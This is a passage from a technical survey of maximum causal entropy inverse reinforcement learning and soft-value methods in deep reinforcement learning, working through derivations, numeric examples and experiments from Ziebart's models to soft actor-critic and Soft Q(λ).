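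Bad outcomes barely affect a gamble's value in the 2008 recursion. If the losing outcome paid $-100$ instead of 0, the gamble's average would fall to $-45$, but its value in the recursion would fall by less than $0.0001$. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shortcut that gives a reward of 1 or $-100$ with equal probability and a longer route that always gives 1. The path model can still favour the shortcut if the agent discounts the future steeply enough. Their example simplifies one in Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), which develops the theory at length.

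Ziebart and colleagues knew in 2008 that they were approximating. Their starting formula draws an outcome for every action in advance, finds the path distribution for the resulting deterministic MDP, and averages over the draws. Even this formula gives the agent foresight, so it gambles 98.2 per cent of the time when the coin would win and 0.2 per cent when it would lose, or 49.2 per cent overall. To make the formula tractable, they assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every draw. In this example, the partition function is 22,430 for a winning draw and 404 for a losing one. The approximation is much more accurate when outcomes differ little in value, since $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{V}]$ is then close to the mean of $V$ plus half its variance.

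The error also distorts inferred rewards. If a demonstrator gambles with probability $0.269$ and the payoff is the only feature, with a true weight of 1, the average payoff is $5.73$. The path model reproduces this average at a weight of $0.018$, because at larger weights it predicts too many wins. An analyst would conclude that the demonstrator barely cares about the payoff. The fitted policy gambles about half the time and actually earns $5.50$ on average, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal performance fails too.

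### Conditioning only on the past

The remedy came from information theory, where researchers had studied communication channels with feedback. Let $S_{1:T}$ and $A_{1:T}$ be the states and actions over $T$ steps. The probability of the actions causally conditioned on the states is

$$P(A^T\|S^T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(A_t\mid S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1}).$$

Ordinary conditional probability has $S_{1:T}$ in place of $S_{1:t}$, so each action may depend on states that have not yet occurred. The causal entropy is the expected value of $-\log P(A^T\|S^T)$, or equivalently

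$$H(A^T\|S^T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(A_t\mid S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1}).$$

The causal entropy is $0.582$ for the agent that gambles with probability $0.269$. The entropy of the action conditional on all states is zero, because the payoff reveals which option the agent chose. Ziebart and colleagues note that causal entropy is never smaller than conditional entropy, since information from the future can only reduce uncertainty.

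Causal entropy also differs from the entropy of the whole path, which Gleave and Toyer split into the causal entropy and the entropy of the transitions. In the example, the coin adds $0.269\times\log2=0.186$ to the path entropy. Maximising path entropy would reward the agent for choosing actions with unpredictable results, even if the model kept the true odds. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the transition entropy "bonus entropy".

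| Model | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 path distribution | 9.31 | 0.965 |
| Entropy of whole paths, with the true odds | 5.69 | 0.424 |
| Causal entropy | 5 | 0.269 |

The 2008 and 2010 models are more closely related than the table suggests, because both minimise the KL divergence from the dynamics, meaning the product of the transition probabilities along each path. Snoswell and colleagues prove that the 2008 distribution minimises this divergence among all path distributions that match the observed features. The 2010 model searches only the subset that some policy can produce. Within that subset, the transition probabilities cancel from the log-ratio, leaving $\sum_t\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)$, so the KL divergence is minus the causal entropy. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) justifies using causal entropy on the grounds that the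 best distribution over paths may not factor into a policy and the given dynamics.

In 2009, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues published an intermediate version, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, which maximised path entropy relative to the dynamics and moved the average over next states into the exponent, as in the soft Bellman equation. (The printed formula averages $Z$, apparently a misprint for $\log Z$.) But that recursion follows only if the agent cannot alter the transition probabilities, a condition that the 2010 paper built into the optimisation. The same correction appears in work that treats control as probabilistic inference, as *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains.

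### Deriving soft values from feature matching

The 2010 problem is to find the policy with the greatest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's average feature totals $\tilde f$:

$$\max_\pi\;H(A^T\|S^T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\tilde f,$$

with the transition probabilities given. There is no reward in this problem. Introduce a vector of multipliers $\theta$ for the feature constraints and form the Lagrangian:

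$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\theta\cdot f(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big]-\theta\cdot\tilde f.$$

The last term does not depend on the policy. For fixed $\theta$, what remains is an entropy-regularised MDP with reward $\theta\cdot f$ and $\tau=\gamma=1$. At the last step, the agent faces the single decision solved earlier, so its policy is a softmax and its value is a log-sum-exp. Working backwards from $V_{T+1}=0$ gives

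$$Q_t(s,a)=\theta\cdot f(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_{t+1}(s')],\qquad V_t(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)},\qquad \pi_t(a\mid s)=e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)}.$$

The expectation over next states stays outside the logarithm because the agent chooses its action before it learns the outcome.

One finds $\theta$ by minimising the Lagrangian's maximum, $\mathbb{E}[V_1(s_1)]-\theta\cdot\tilde f$, which is convex in $\theta$. The learning loop is the same as in 2008, except that its backward pass uses the new recursion. In the gamble example, the method recovers the weight of 1. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds again because the feature totals now come from a policy the agent can follow.

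If $\pi_\theta$ matches the features for some $\theta$, it solves the original problem. Every other policy that matches the features has the same expected $\theta\cdot f$, so one with higher causal entropy would achieve a higher objective than $\pi_\theta$ in the regularised MDP. This is impossible because $\pi_\theta$ is optimal there.

Such a $\theta$ need not exist. Ziebart and colleagues require that some policy can achieve the observed feature totals, and they assume that the solution gives every action positive probability. A small sample can violate the first condition by chance. If ten demonstrators all gamble and eight win, their average payoff is 8, but no policy has an expected payoff above 6. To avoid this, one can estimate how often the demonstrators choose each action and compute the feature totals from the known odds. The second condition fails if the demonstrators always take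 the safe option, since the model approaches that behaviour only as the weight goes to infinity.

Gleave and Toyer warn that the problem is not convex in general when written in terms of the policy, because the probabilities of successive actions multiply. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by treating the whole causally conditioned distribution as the variable. Its entropy is concave and the feature constraints are linear in it, so under the two conditions above, solving the dual problem also solves the original.

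### Protection against the worst case

Ziebart and colleagues justify choosing the policy with the greatest causal entropy with a theorem about prediction, which extends a 2003 result of Grünwald and Dawid. An observer predicts each action from the states and actions so far, and incurs a log loss of $-\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)$ for the action that occurs. An adversary may pick any behaviour that has the observed feature totals. By the theorem, the maximum causal entropy policy minimises the observer's worst-case expected loss.

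The proof is short. Under $\pi_\theta$, the loss at each step is $V_t(s_t)-Q_t(s_t,a_t)$. Substituting the formula for $Q_t$ and adding up over the steps cancels the intermediate values on average, so the total expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_1(s_1)]-\theta\cdot\tilde f.$$

This is the causal entropy of $\pi_\theta$, and it is the same for every behaviour the adversary may choose. If the observer predicts with another policy, the adversary can follow $\pi_\theta$. The expected loss is then the causal entropy of $\pi_\theta$ plus a KL divergence, so it is at least as high as before.

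For the driver who averages 7 miles of interstate over three routes, the maximum entropy probabilities give an expected loss of $0.975$ whether the driver mixes the two extreme routes or avoids the route with no interstate. An observer who predicted $0.3$, $0$ and $0.7$ would have a lower expected loss if the driver mixed the extreme routes, but an infinite loss if the driver ever took the middle one.

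The theorem assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the exact feature averages, and it applies only to log loss and to predictions made in order, without knowledge of later states. *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, a follow-up by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, restates the criterion in terms of betting, where the same distribution maximises the worst-case growth rate of a gambler's money. Neither version guarantees accurate predictions. If the observer has no features and every state offers the same number of actions, the best worst-case prediction is a uniform guess. The theorem also doesn't show that $\theta$ describes what the demonstrator wants.

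### Hovering and pursuit

Ziebart and colleagues tested the theory in simulation in their 2010 paper. In the first experiment, they inferred a cost function for hovering a helicopter. The simulator had linear dynamics and random disturbances, and costs were quadratic in the state and the controls. The soft values are therefore also quadratic and the policy is Gaussian, so the recursion reduces to matrix algebra. They generated five demonstrations of 100 steps each by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller. They then fitted the causal entropy model and maximum margin planning, computed the optimal controller for each learned cost, and scored both controllers on the true cost.

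The controller from maximum margin planning performed poorly because no cost function makes the noisy demonstrations optimal. The method had already shown this weakness with inconsistent drivers. The causal entropy controller did at least as well as the demonstrations. The theory predicts this when the features match exactly, because the soft policy then has the same expected cost as the demonstrator, and removing the policy's random variation can only lower a quadratic cost. However, the test favoured the model, because the true cost belonged to the family it could learn and the demonstrations' only flaw was added noise.

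The second experiment compared causal entropy directly with a model that treats the agent as if it could control random outcomes. Three agents took turns moving on a four-by-four grid. Each agent had a probability between $0.2$ and 1 that an attempted move would succeed, and each gained or lost utility from sharing a square with each of the others. Ziebart and colleagues computed optimal policies for a range of planning horizons and mixed them to produce varied behaviour. The agents sometimes used elaborate tactics, such as one evader helping its pursuer to corner a more attractive target. For each of six settings, they trained the models on five trajectories of 40 steps and tested them on a sixth.

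Ziebart and colleagues compared the causal entropy model with a latent conditional random field, which averages over future states as the 2008 recursion does. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per action. The causal entropy model had consistently lower perplexity across the three agents and six settings. Neither model had generated the data, so this comparison is fairer than the helicopter test. But the observer had to infer all three agents' utilities at once, a problem that Ziebart and colleagues could solve only approximately, by updating one agent at a time.

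### What was new in 2010

Rust had already used the same recursion, with a discount factor, in his 1987 study of bus engines. His version also takes an ordinary expectation over next states, but he derived the log-sum-exp from Gumbel shocks. The 2010 paper cites neither Rust nor Todorov. It derives the same soft values by matching features and assuming as little else as possible about the choices, and it gives a worst-case guarantee for the resulting predictions. An observer can therefore use the formula without believing that the agent has Gumbel shocks or prefers to act randomly.

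Unlike Todorov's and Kappen's methods, the new theory allows actions whose outcomes the agent cannot control, but its equation is no longer linear. It also applies beyond MDPs. In *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013) describe the general task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. In 2010 they had already used the theory to predict the actions of a mechanic who must decide which parts of a car to test or replace without seeing which have failed. Their model predicted these actions better than one based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. In his thesis, Ziebart also predicts pedestrians' movements from weeks of indoor tracking, and adds constraints from game theory that require each player's behaviour to be rational given the others'.

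## Soft values in deep reinforcement learning, 2012 to 2020

The causal entropy model of 2010 requires the transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learning agent does not have. The agent must learn how to act from the states and rewards it encounters. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks represent the agent's policy and value estimates, so what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. Soft values entered this field through an argument that treats choosing actions as inference, and through several learning algorithms.

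### Control as inference

Imagine an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random for $T$ steps. At each step a biased coin comes up 1 with probability

$$p(O_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\exp\big(r(s_t,a_t)/\tau\big).$$

Sergey Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* calls $O_t$ an optimality variable. The formula gives a valid probability only if no reward is positive, but subtracting the largest reward from all of them ensures this. Control then becomes the problem of inferring which actions the agent probably took, given that every coin came up 1.

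For the choice between rewards of 1 and 0 at $\tau=1$, the shifted rewards are 0 and $-1$, so the coin comes up 1 with probability 1 after the better action and $e^{-1}=0.368$ after the worse one. If the agent chooses at random, the coin comes up 1 with probability $(1+0.368)/2=0.684$. By Bayes' rule, given that the coin came up 1, the agent took the better action with probability $0.5/0.684=0.731$, which is the softmax probability.

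With several steps, the calculation runs backwards from the last one. Let $\beta_t(s,a)$ be the probability that every coin from step $t$ onwards comes up 1, given the current state and action, and let $\beta_t(s)$ be its average over uniformly random actions. These "backward messages" satisfy

$$\beta_t(s,a)=e^{r(s,a)/\tau}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta_{t+1}(s').$$

Let $Q_t(s,a)=\tau\log\beta_t(s,a)$ and $V_t(s)=\tau\log\beta_t(s)$. $V_t$ is the log-sum-exp of $Q_t$ with uniform reference probabilities inside the sum. If transitions are deterministic, $Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+V_{t+1}(s')$, so the logarithms of the messages, scaled by $\tau$, are the soft values with a KL penalty against a uniform reference.

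If transitions are random, the recursion instead contains $\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}[e^{V_{t+1}(s')/\tau}]$, the term that made the 2008 path model overvalue gambles. The term comes from Bayes' rule, because a run of successes is evidence of lucky transitions as well as good actions.

Variational inference removes the error. It replaces a posterior distribution with the closest member of a restricted family, here the path distributions $q_\pi$ that result from following some policy $\pi$ under the true transition probabilities. As in the 2010 model, those probabilities cancel from the log-ratio, leaving

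$$\log P(O_{1:T}=1)=\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}_t\big)\Big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\pi\,\|\,\text{posterior}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the policy's divergence from uniform in state $s_t$. The left-hand side does not depend on the policy, so bringing $q_\pi$ as close as possible to the posterior is the same as maximising the expected soft return. The solution is the soft Bellman equation with an ordinary expectation over next states. With deterministic transitions the last term can reach zero, but with random ones it generally cannot, because the agent does not choose its luck. The argument also works for smaller families, such as Gaussian policies or policies that see only part of the state.

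Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, had already used this construction, with costs instead of rewards and any starting policy in place of the uniform one. They published a later version in 2012. They showed that the soft solution, which does not solve the original control problem, can serve as the reference policy for another round, and that each round lowers the expected cost unless the policy has stopped changing. In the two-action example, successive rounds at $\tau=1$ give the better action probabilities of $0.731$, $0.881$ and $0.953$. For a single decision like this one, $k$ rounds at temperature 1 are equivalent to one round at temperature $1/k$. In 2010 Rawlik and colleagues proved that the expected costs converge, but only conjectured that the policies become optimal.

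### Uncertainty about the environment

The inference argument assumes known rewards and transitions, but a learning agent has to estimate them, and its actions affect what it learns. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the framework ignores this. The framework's "posterior" over optimality variables is not the agent's probability, given its data, that an action is best.

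Their example has one state and $N$ actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to $N$ give very slightly less. Action 2 always gives $+2$ or always gives $-2$, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. A sensible agent tries action 2 once and then knows which action is best. If the reward is $-2$, the agent receives 3 less on that trial than it would have from action 1, so its average regret, meaning reward lost for lack of knowledge, is $1.5$.

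A soft Q-learning agent values action 2 at its average reward of 0 and every other action at about 1. At temperature $\tau$, it therefore tries action 2 with probability $1/(1+(N-1)e^{1/\tau})$. With ten actions, it takes an average of about 25 episodes to first try action 2 at $\tau=1$ and 198,000 at $\tau=0.1$. Raising the temperature shortens the wait, but even a uniformly random agent waits $N$ episodes on average. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore find that regret grows in proportion to $N$ even at the best temperature.

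Their repair is to average the exponentials over the agent's beliefs, instead of exponentiating the average. At $\tau=1$, action 2 then has weight $\tfrac12(e^2+e^{-2})=3.76$, compared with $e=2.72$ for each of the others. The effect is much stronger at low temperature:

| Probability of trying the unknown action, $N=10$ | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentiate the average reward | 0.039 | 0.000005 |
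| Average the exponentiated reward | 0.133 | 0.9992 |

The same optimism led to errors in the 2008 path model, where it applied to gambles, whose odds do not improve when the agent tries them. It is justified here because each action's reward is unknown but fixed, so the agent can try an action and repeat it if it turns out well.

For problems with several steps, the repair becomes an algorithm called K-learning, which O'Donoghue had introduced in 2018. It solves

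$$K(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau\,n(s,a)}+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tau\log\sum_{a'}e^{K(s',a')/\tau},$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the agent's current estimates, $n(s,a)$ counts its past visits and $\sigma$ is a constant. Apart from a prescribed schedule for the temperature, the only difference from the soft Bellman equation is a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience of an action. K-learning comes with a bound on its average regret that matches the best one known in 2020 for Thompson sampling, up to logarithmic factors. Thompson sampling draws an environment at random from the agent's beliefs and acts optimally for it. In the unknown-action example its average regret is 2, and that of K-learning is at most $2.2$.

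The second test, DeepSea, is a grid of $N$ rows and $N$ columns. The agent starts at the top left and drops one row per step, moving either left or right, with a small penalty for moving right. The only positive reward is at the bottom right, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. Random choices succeed on average once in $2^N$ episodes, or about once in a million for $N=20$. K-learning and Thompson sampling handled large grids but soft Q-learning did not, whether the methods used tables of values or small neural networks.

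The objection is sound, but it concerns exploration and does not affect the derivation of soft values for a known MDP. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that algorithms from this family perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck, and they leave open how K-learning would perform in large problems.

### Learning soft values from noisy estimates

Another reason to use soft values in learning is that the ordinary maximum is unreliable when its inputs are noisy. Q-learning moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, and the maximum tends to select an estimate that is too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the estimate of each is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The maximum averages $0.5$, while a log-sum-exp with uniform reference probabilities averages $0.217$ at $\tau=1$ and $0.025$ at $\tau=10$.

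Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, built an algorithm called G-learning on this observation. Written with rewards instead of their costs, and with step size $\alpha$, its update is

$$G(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,G(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\tau\log\sum_{a'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a'\mid s')\,e^{G(s',a')/\tau}\Big).$$

The G-learning update undervalues the next state at a very high temperature $\tau$, where it averages over the reference policy, and overvalues it at zero temperature, where it takes the maximum. The target changes continuously between these extremes, so some intermediate temperature removes the bias, but finding it would require knowing the true values. Fox and colleagues instead increase $1/\tau$ in proportion to the number of updates, so G-learning begins by evaluating the reference policy and gradually turns into Q-learning,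 whose solution is optimal for the original rewards.

They tested G-learning on an eight-by-eight grid where moves could slip at random, averaging 100 runs of 250,000 updates. With noisy costs, it approached the optimal values and policy faster than Q-learning, Double Q-learning (which keeps two estimates to reduce the same bias) and $\Psi$-learning, which came from the work of Rawlik and colleagues. Even an algorithm that only evaluated the uniformly random policy beat Q-learning at first, which suggests that many of Q-learning's early updates go to correcting bad estimates. However, G-learning had the advantage of five preliminary runs in each domain to choose how fast the temperature should fall.

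In another test, the agent had to walk along a cliff while it occasionally took random steps. Q-learning found the shortest route, along the edge, and often fell off. G-learning stayed further from the edge while its temperature was high. To be safe near the edge, the agent must almost never step down, which incurs a large KL penalty, while further inland it can move more randomly without risk.

### Soft Q-learning with continuous actions

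G-learning stores a number for each state and action, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint torques. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* introduced soft Q-learning for such problems. A neural network $Q_\theta$ represents soft $Q$, and training reduces the squared error

$$\tfrac12\Big(Q_\theta(s,a)-r-\gamma V_{\bar\theta}(s')\Big)^2,$$

where $\bar\theta$ is an older copy of the weights, kept fixed for a while so that the target does not move with every update. The method is off-policy, which means that it can learn from actions that some other policy chose, including the agent's own earlier ones.

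Two steps that are trivial with a short list of actions become hard with continuous ones. One is the soft value, an integral over all actions. The algorithm estimates it by drawing actions from some density $q$ and reweighting them:

$$V_\theta(s)=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\Big[\frac{\exp(Q_\theta(s,a)/\tau)}{q(a)}\Big].$$

If $q$ is the softmax policy, the fraction is the same for every action and a single sample gives $V$ exactly. Otherwise, the logarithm of a finite-sample average underestimates $V$ in expectation.

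The other hard step is drawing an action from a density proportional to $\exp(Q_\theta/\tau)$, which may have many peaks. Soft Q-learning trains a second network to turn random noise into actions, using Stein variational gradient descent to bring the distribution of its outputs close to the target density. The aim was to learn every good way of doing a task. An agent that has learned several ways to move forward is less likely to get stuck with a poor one, and can later specialise in running or bounding. Experiments with simulated swimming and walking robots confirmed that the method improved exploration and made transfer to new tasks easier.

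### Consistency along a path

Soft Q-learning passes information back one step at a time. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to learn from whole stretches of experience. For deterministic transitions, the formula for the optimal policy rearranges to

$$V^*_\tau(s)-\gamma V^*_\tau(s')=r(s,a)-\tau\log\pi^*_\tau(a\mid s).$$

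Multiply the equation for the $i$-th step of a path by $\gamma^i$ and add the equations up. The intermediate values cancel, and over $d$ steps

$$V^*_\tau(s_0)-\gamma^dV^*_\tau(s_d)=\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\gamma^i\big[r(s_i,a_i)-\tau\log\pi^*_\tau(a_i\mid s_i)\big].$$

This holds for every sequence of actions, even bad ones, because a worse action has a higher surprise, which makes up for its lower reward. In the repeated choice between rewards of 1 and 0 with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=1$, every state is worth $13.13$. An agent that chooses the worse action twice collects no reward, but its surprise is $1.313$ each time, for a discounted total of $2.495$. The left-hand side is $13.13\times(1-0.81)$, which is also $2.495$. Ordinary optimal values satisfy no such identity, since the rewards that follow a suboptimal action do not determine the optimal value.

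The converse also holds: if a value function and a policy satisfy the one-step equation for every state and action, both are optimal. Path consistency learning (PCL) therefore trains a value network $V_\phi$ and a policy network $\pi_\theta$ to reduce the squared gap between the two sides of the multi-step identity. Let $C$ be the right-hand side minus the left. The updates change the weights by amounts proportional to

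$$\Delta\theta\propto C\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\gamma^i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i),\qquad \Delta\phi\propto C\,\nabla\big(V_\phi(s_0)-\gamma^dV_\phi(s_d)\big).$$

When a path earns more than the value network predicted, path consistency learning (PCL) raises the probabilities of the path's actions and the value of its first state. PCL applies these updates to new paths and to old ones stored in a replay buffer. In a variant with a single network for soft $Q$, setting the path length $d$ to 1 gives a form of soft Q-learning.

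With random transitions, the path consistency identity holds only after averaging over next states. The squared gap on a sampled path then includes the variance of the outcomes, so minimising it gives a biased answer, as Nachum and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers later applied path consistency to text generation, which avoids this bias because its transitions are deterministic.

In 2017, PCL significantly outperformed strong actor-critic and Q-learning baselines on several benchmarks, which the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes as algorithmic tasks. The survey also covers a successor, Trust-PCL, which adds a relative-entropy term for stability. Its inventors tested it on standard continuous control tasks.

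### Soft actor-critic

The sampling network in soft Q-learning has to follow a density of any shape. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, replaced this scheme with an explicit policy, the actor, and a network that estimates the soft values of that policy, the critic. The algorithm alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation computes the soft $Q$ of the current policy by repeating

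$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')-\tau\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big].$$

This needs only sampled actions from the current policy, with no integral and no reweighting. Policy improvement then picks, from the family of policies that the actor can represent, the one closest to the softmax of those values:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)=\arg\min_{\pi'}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\,\Big\|\,\frac{\exp(Q^\pi_\tau(s,\cdot)/\tau)}{Z(s)}\Big).$$

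Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[Q^\pi_\tau]+\tau H(\pi')$. The old policy is in the family and scores exactly $V^\pi_\tau(s)$, so the new one scores at least as much in every state. Using the new policy for one step and then reverting to the old one is therefore no worse than using the old one throughout. Repeating the argument at each later step shows that using the new policy throughout is no worse either.

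The guarantee assumes exact evaluation, but the algorithm takes small gradient steps on both networks, using transitions from a replay buffer. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) contrasts the algorithm with DDPG, a popular earlier method that also reuses old data but trains a deterministic actor to maximise $Q$.

The actor is usually a Gaussian, which has only one peak, so the direction of the KL divergence matters. Levine's tutorial gives an example in which actions near $-1$ and $+1$ earn high rewards and actions near 0 earn low ones. Fitting a Gaussian to the good actions by regression centres it at 0, the worst choice. Soft actor-critic's divergence penalises the actor for putting probability where the target has little, so if the peaks are well separated, the Gaussian settles on one of them. The agent avoids the bad actions in the middle but loses the other good option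 and some of the variety that motivated soft Q-learning.

Later versions of soft actor-critic also choose the temperature automatically. The designer specifies a target entropy $\bar H$, and the algorithm treats $\tau$ as the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the policy's average entropy be at least $\bar H$. After each batch of data it changes $\tau$ in proportion to $\bar H-H(\pi)$, so the temperature rises when the policy is too predictable and falls when it is too random. In the two-action example, a target of $0.582$ leads to $\tau=1$. If the rewards are 10 and 0 instead, the temperature settles at 10 and the action probabilities stay the same. The designer no longer has to match the temperature to the scale of the rewards, but must still choose the target, and for continuous actions its meaning depends on the units of the action.

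In the 2018 experiments, soft actor-critic outperformed earlier on-policy and off-policy methods on a range of continuous control benchmarks. Its results also varied little between random seeds, unlike those of other off-policy algorithms. Later algorithms, several of them built on soft actor-critic, have beaten those scores.

### The entropy bonus in A3C

Many deep reinforcement learning systems used entropy without soft values. The best-known is A3C, from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which runs many copies of an agent in parallel and credits its entropy term to Williams and Peng. Its policy gradient at each visited state is

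$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(R_t-V(s_t)\big)+\tau\,\nabla H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big),$$

where $R_t$ is an estimate of the ordinary return. The second term is an entropy bonus. Since $R_t$ contains no entropy, an action gets no credit for the entropy available after it.

Schulman and colleagues compare the KL penalty to mental effort. In this analogy, an entropy bonus accounts for the effort of the present decision, and a soft return also accounts for the effort that the decision will require later. Levine points out in his tutorial that the soft return is easier to implement, because it only requires subtracting $\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)$ from each reward.

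Schulman and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in practice by training agents on Atari games with each version, using A2C, a synchronous form of A3C. They set $\tau=0.01$ and trained for 320 million frames with three random seeds. The soft return did as well as the entropy bonus, or possibly slightly better, even though they had tuned the other settings for the bonus. At such a low temperature, future entropy adds little to the return, so the test was unlikely to show a large difference.

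In a second Atari experiment, Schulman and colleagues replaced the maximum in standard deep Q-learning with a log-sum-exp at $\tau=0.1$. In two runs per game, the entropy version seemed to do slightly better than ordinary Q-learning, while the version with a KL penalty against a uniform policy did worse. The two versions differ only in that the entropy version adds an extra $\tau\log|A|$ to the reward at each step. In a game with six actions this is $0.18$, which adds up to about 18 over a long game when discounted at $\gamma=0.99$. They conclude that the apparent benefit of entropy may come from this constant, which rewards the agent for staying alive longer.

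### When soft Q-learning is a policy gradient method

Q-learning and policy gradients look like different approaches, since Q-learning fits values and policy gradients adjust action probabilities directly. Schulman and colleagues proved that with KL regularisation their expected updates can be identical. Start with a single decision. A network outputs $q_\theta(a)$, and its weighted log-sum-exp $v_\theta$ and softmax policy $\pi_\theta$ satisfy

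$$q_\theta(a)=v_\theta+\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}.$$

Substitute this into the gradient of the squared error $\tfrac12(q_\theta(a)-r)^2$ and average over actions drawn from $\pi_\theta$. The result splits into two parts:

$$-\tau\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[r-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\;+\;\nabla\,\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v_\theta-\hat v)^2\big],\qquad \hat v=r-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

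with $\hat v$ and the distribution of actions held fixed in the second part. The first part is the policy gradient and the second fits the value.

Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, the reference is uniform, $\tau=1$ and both $q$ values start at 0. The squared-error gradient is $(-0.5,\,0)$, so learning raises the first $q$ and leaves the second unchanged. This gradient is the sum of a policy part and a value part. The policy part is $(-0.25,\,0.25)$, which moves the two values apart and shifts probability to the better action. The value part is $(-0.25,\,-0.25)$, which raises both values equally without affecting the policy.

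The same decomposition holds for returns over several steps, under strict conditions:

- The values and the policy must come from the same network through the log-sum-exp and softmax formulas.
- The agent must draw its actions from the current policy, which excludes replayed data.
- The return must include the KL penalties at later steps, so the result does not cover A3C's entropy bonus.
- The gradient must treat the visited states and the learning targets as fixed.
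- The value error must have $1/\tau$ times the weight of the policy gradient.

Even then, only the expected gradients are equal, and sample estimates of them can have different variances. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) proves the weaker result that both methods reach the same solution if trained to optimality.

The condition on weights caused instability in practice. At the usual $\tau=0.01$, soft Q-learning implicitly gives the value error a weight of 100, and both methods were unstable at that weight. A2C works well with $0.5$. After Schulman and colleagues rescaled the gradients to match A2C's usual weighting, the Q-learning agent closely followed the policy gradient agent's progress. They suggest that the equivalence partly explains why Q-learning can work even when its value estimates are very inaccurate, since it may still be improving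 the policy. The explanation is only partial because standard deep Q-learning relies on replayed data and an ordinary maximum.

The restriction to current data also affects soft Q-learning over several steps, because the multi-step target is biased if the actions came from another policy. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Soft Q(λ)*, remove this restriction with a rule they call Soft Tree Backup. After $n$ steps, it changes the first estimate by

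$$\Delta Q(s_t,a_t)=\alpha\sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1}\delta_k\prod_{i=t+1}^{k}\gamma\,\pi_Q(a_i\mid s_i),\qquad \delta_k=r_k+\gamma V_Q(s_{k+1})-Q(s_k,a_k),$$

where $V_Q$ and $\pi_Q$ are the log-sum-exp and softmax for the current estimates. Each later error counts only to the extent that the softmax policy would have taken the actions leading to it. The agent therefore does not need to know how the data arose. Unlike the squared gap in PCL, the target also remains correct on average when transitions are random. The price is that information fades quickly along unlikely paths: in the two-action example with $\gamma=0.9$, each choice of the worse action multiplies the weight of later errors by $0.24$. The full Soft Q($\lambda$) algorithm applies the rule after every step, using a running record of which earlier choices deserve credit. Mahajan and Seymour derive it for tables of values and leave experiments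 to future work.

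## What the regulariser does to planning and learning, 2017 to 2026

An entropy or KL term changes how fast an algorithm converges, which policy it converges to and how much data it needs. Theorists worked out most of these effects between 2017 and 2026. The results depend heavily on whether the reference policy stays fixed and on the objective used to measure success.

### Averaging values under softmax probabilities

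Many algorithms choose actions with softmax probabilities but leave the entropy out of their values. They value the next state at the average of its $Q$ values under those probabilities:

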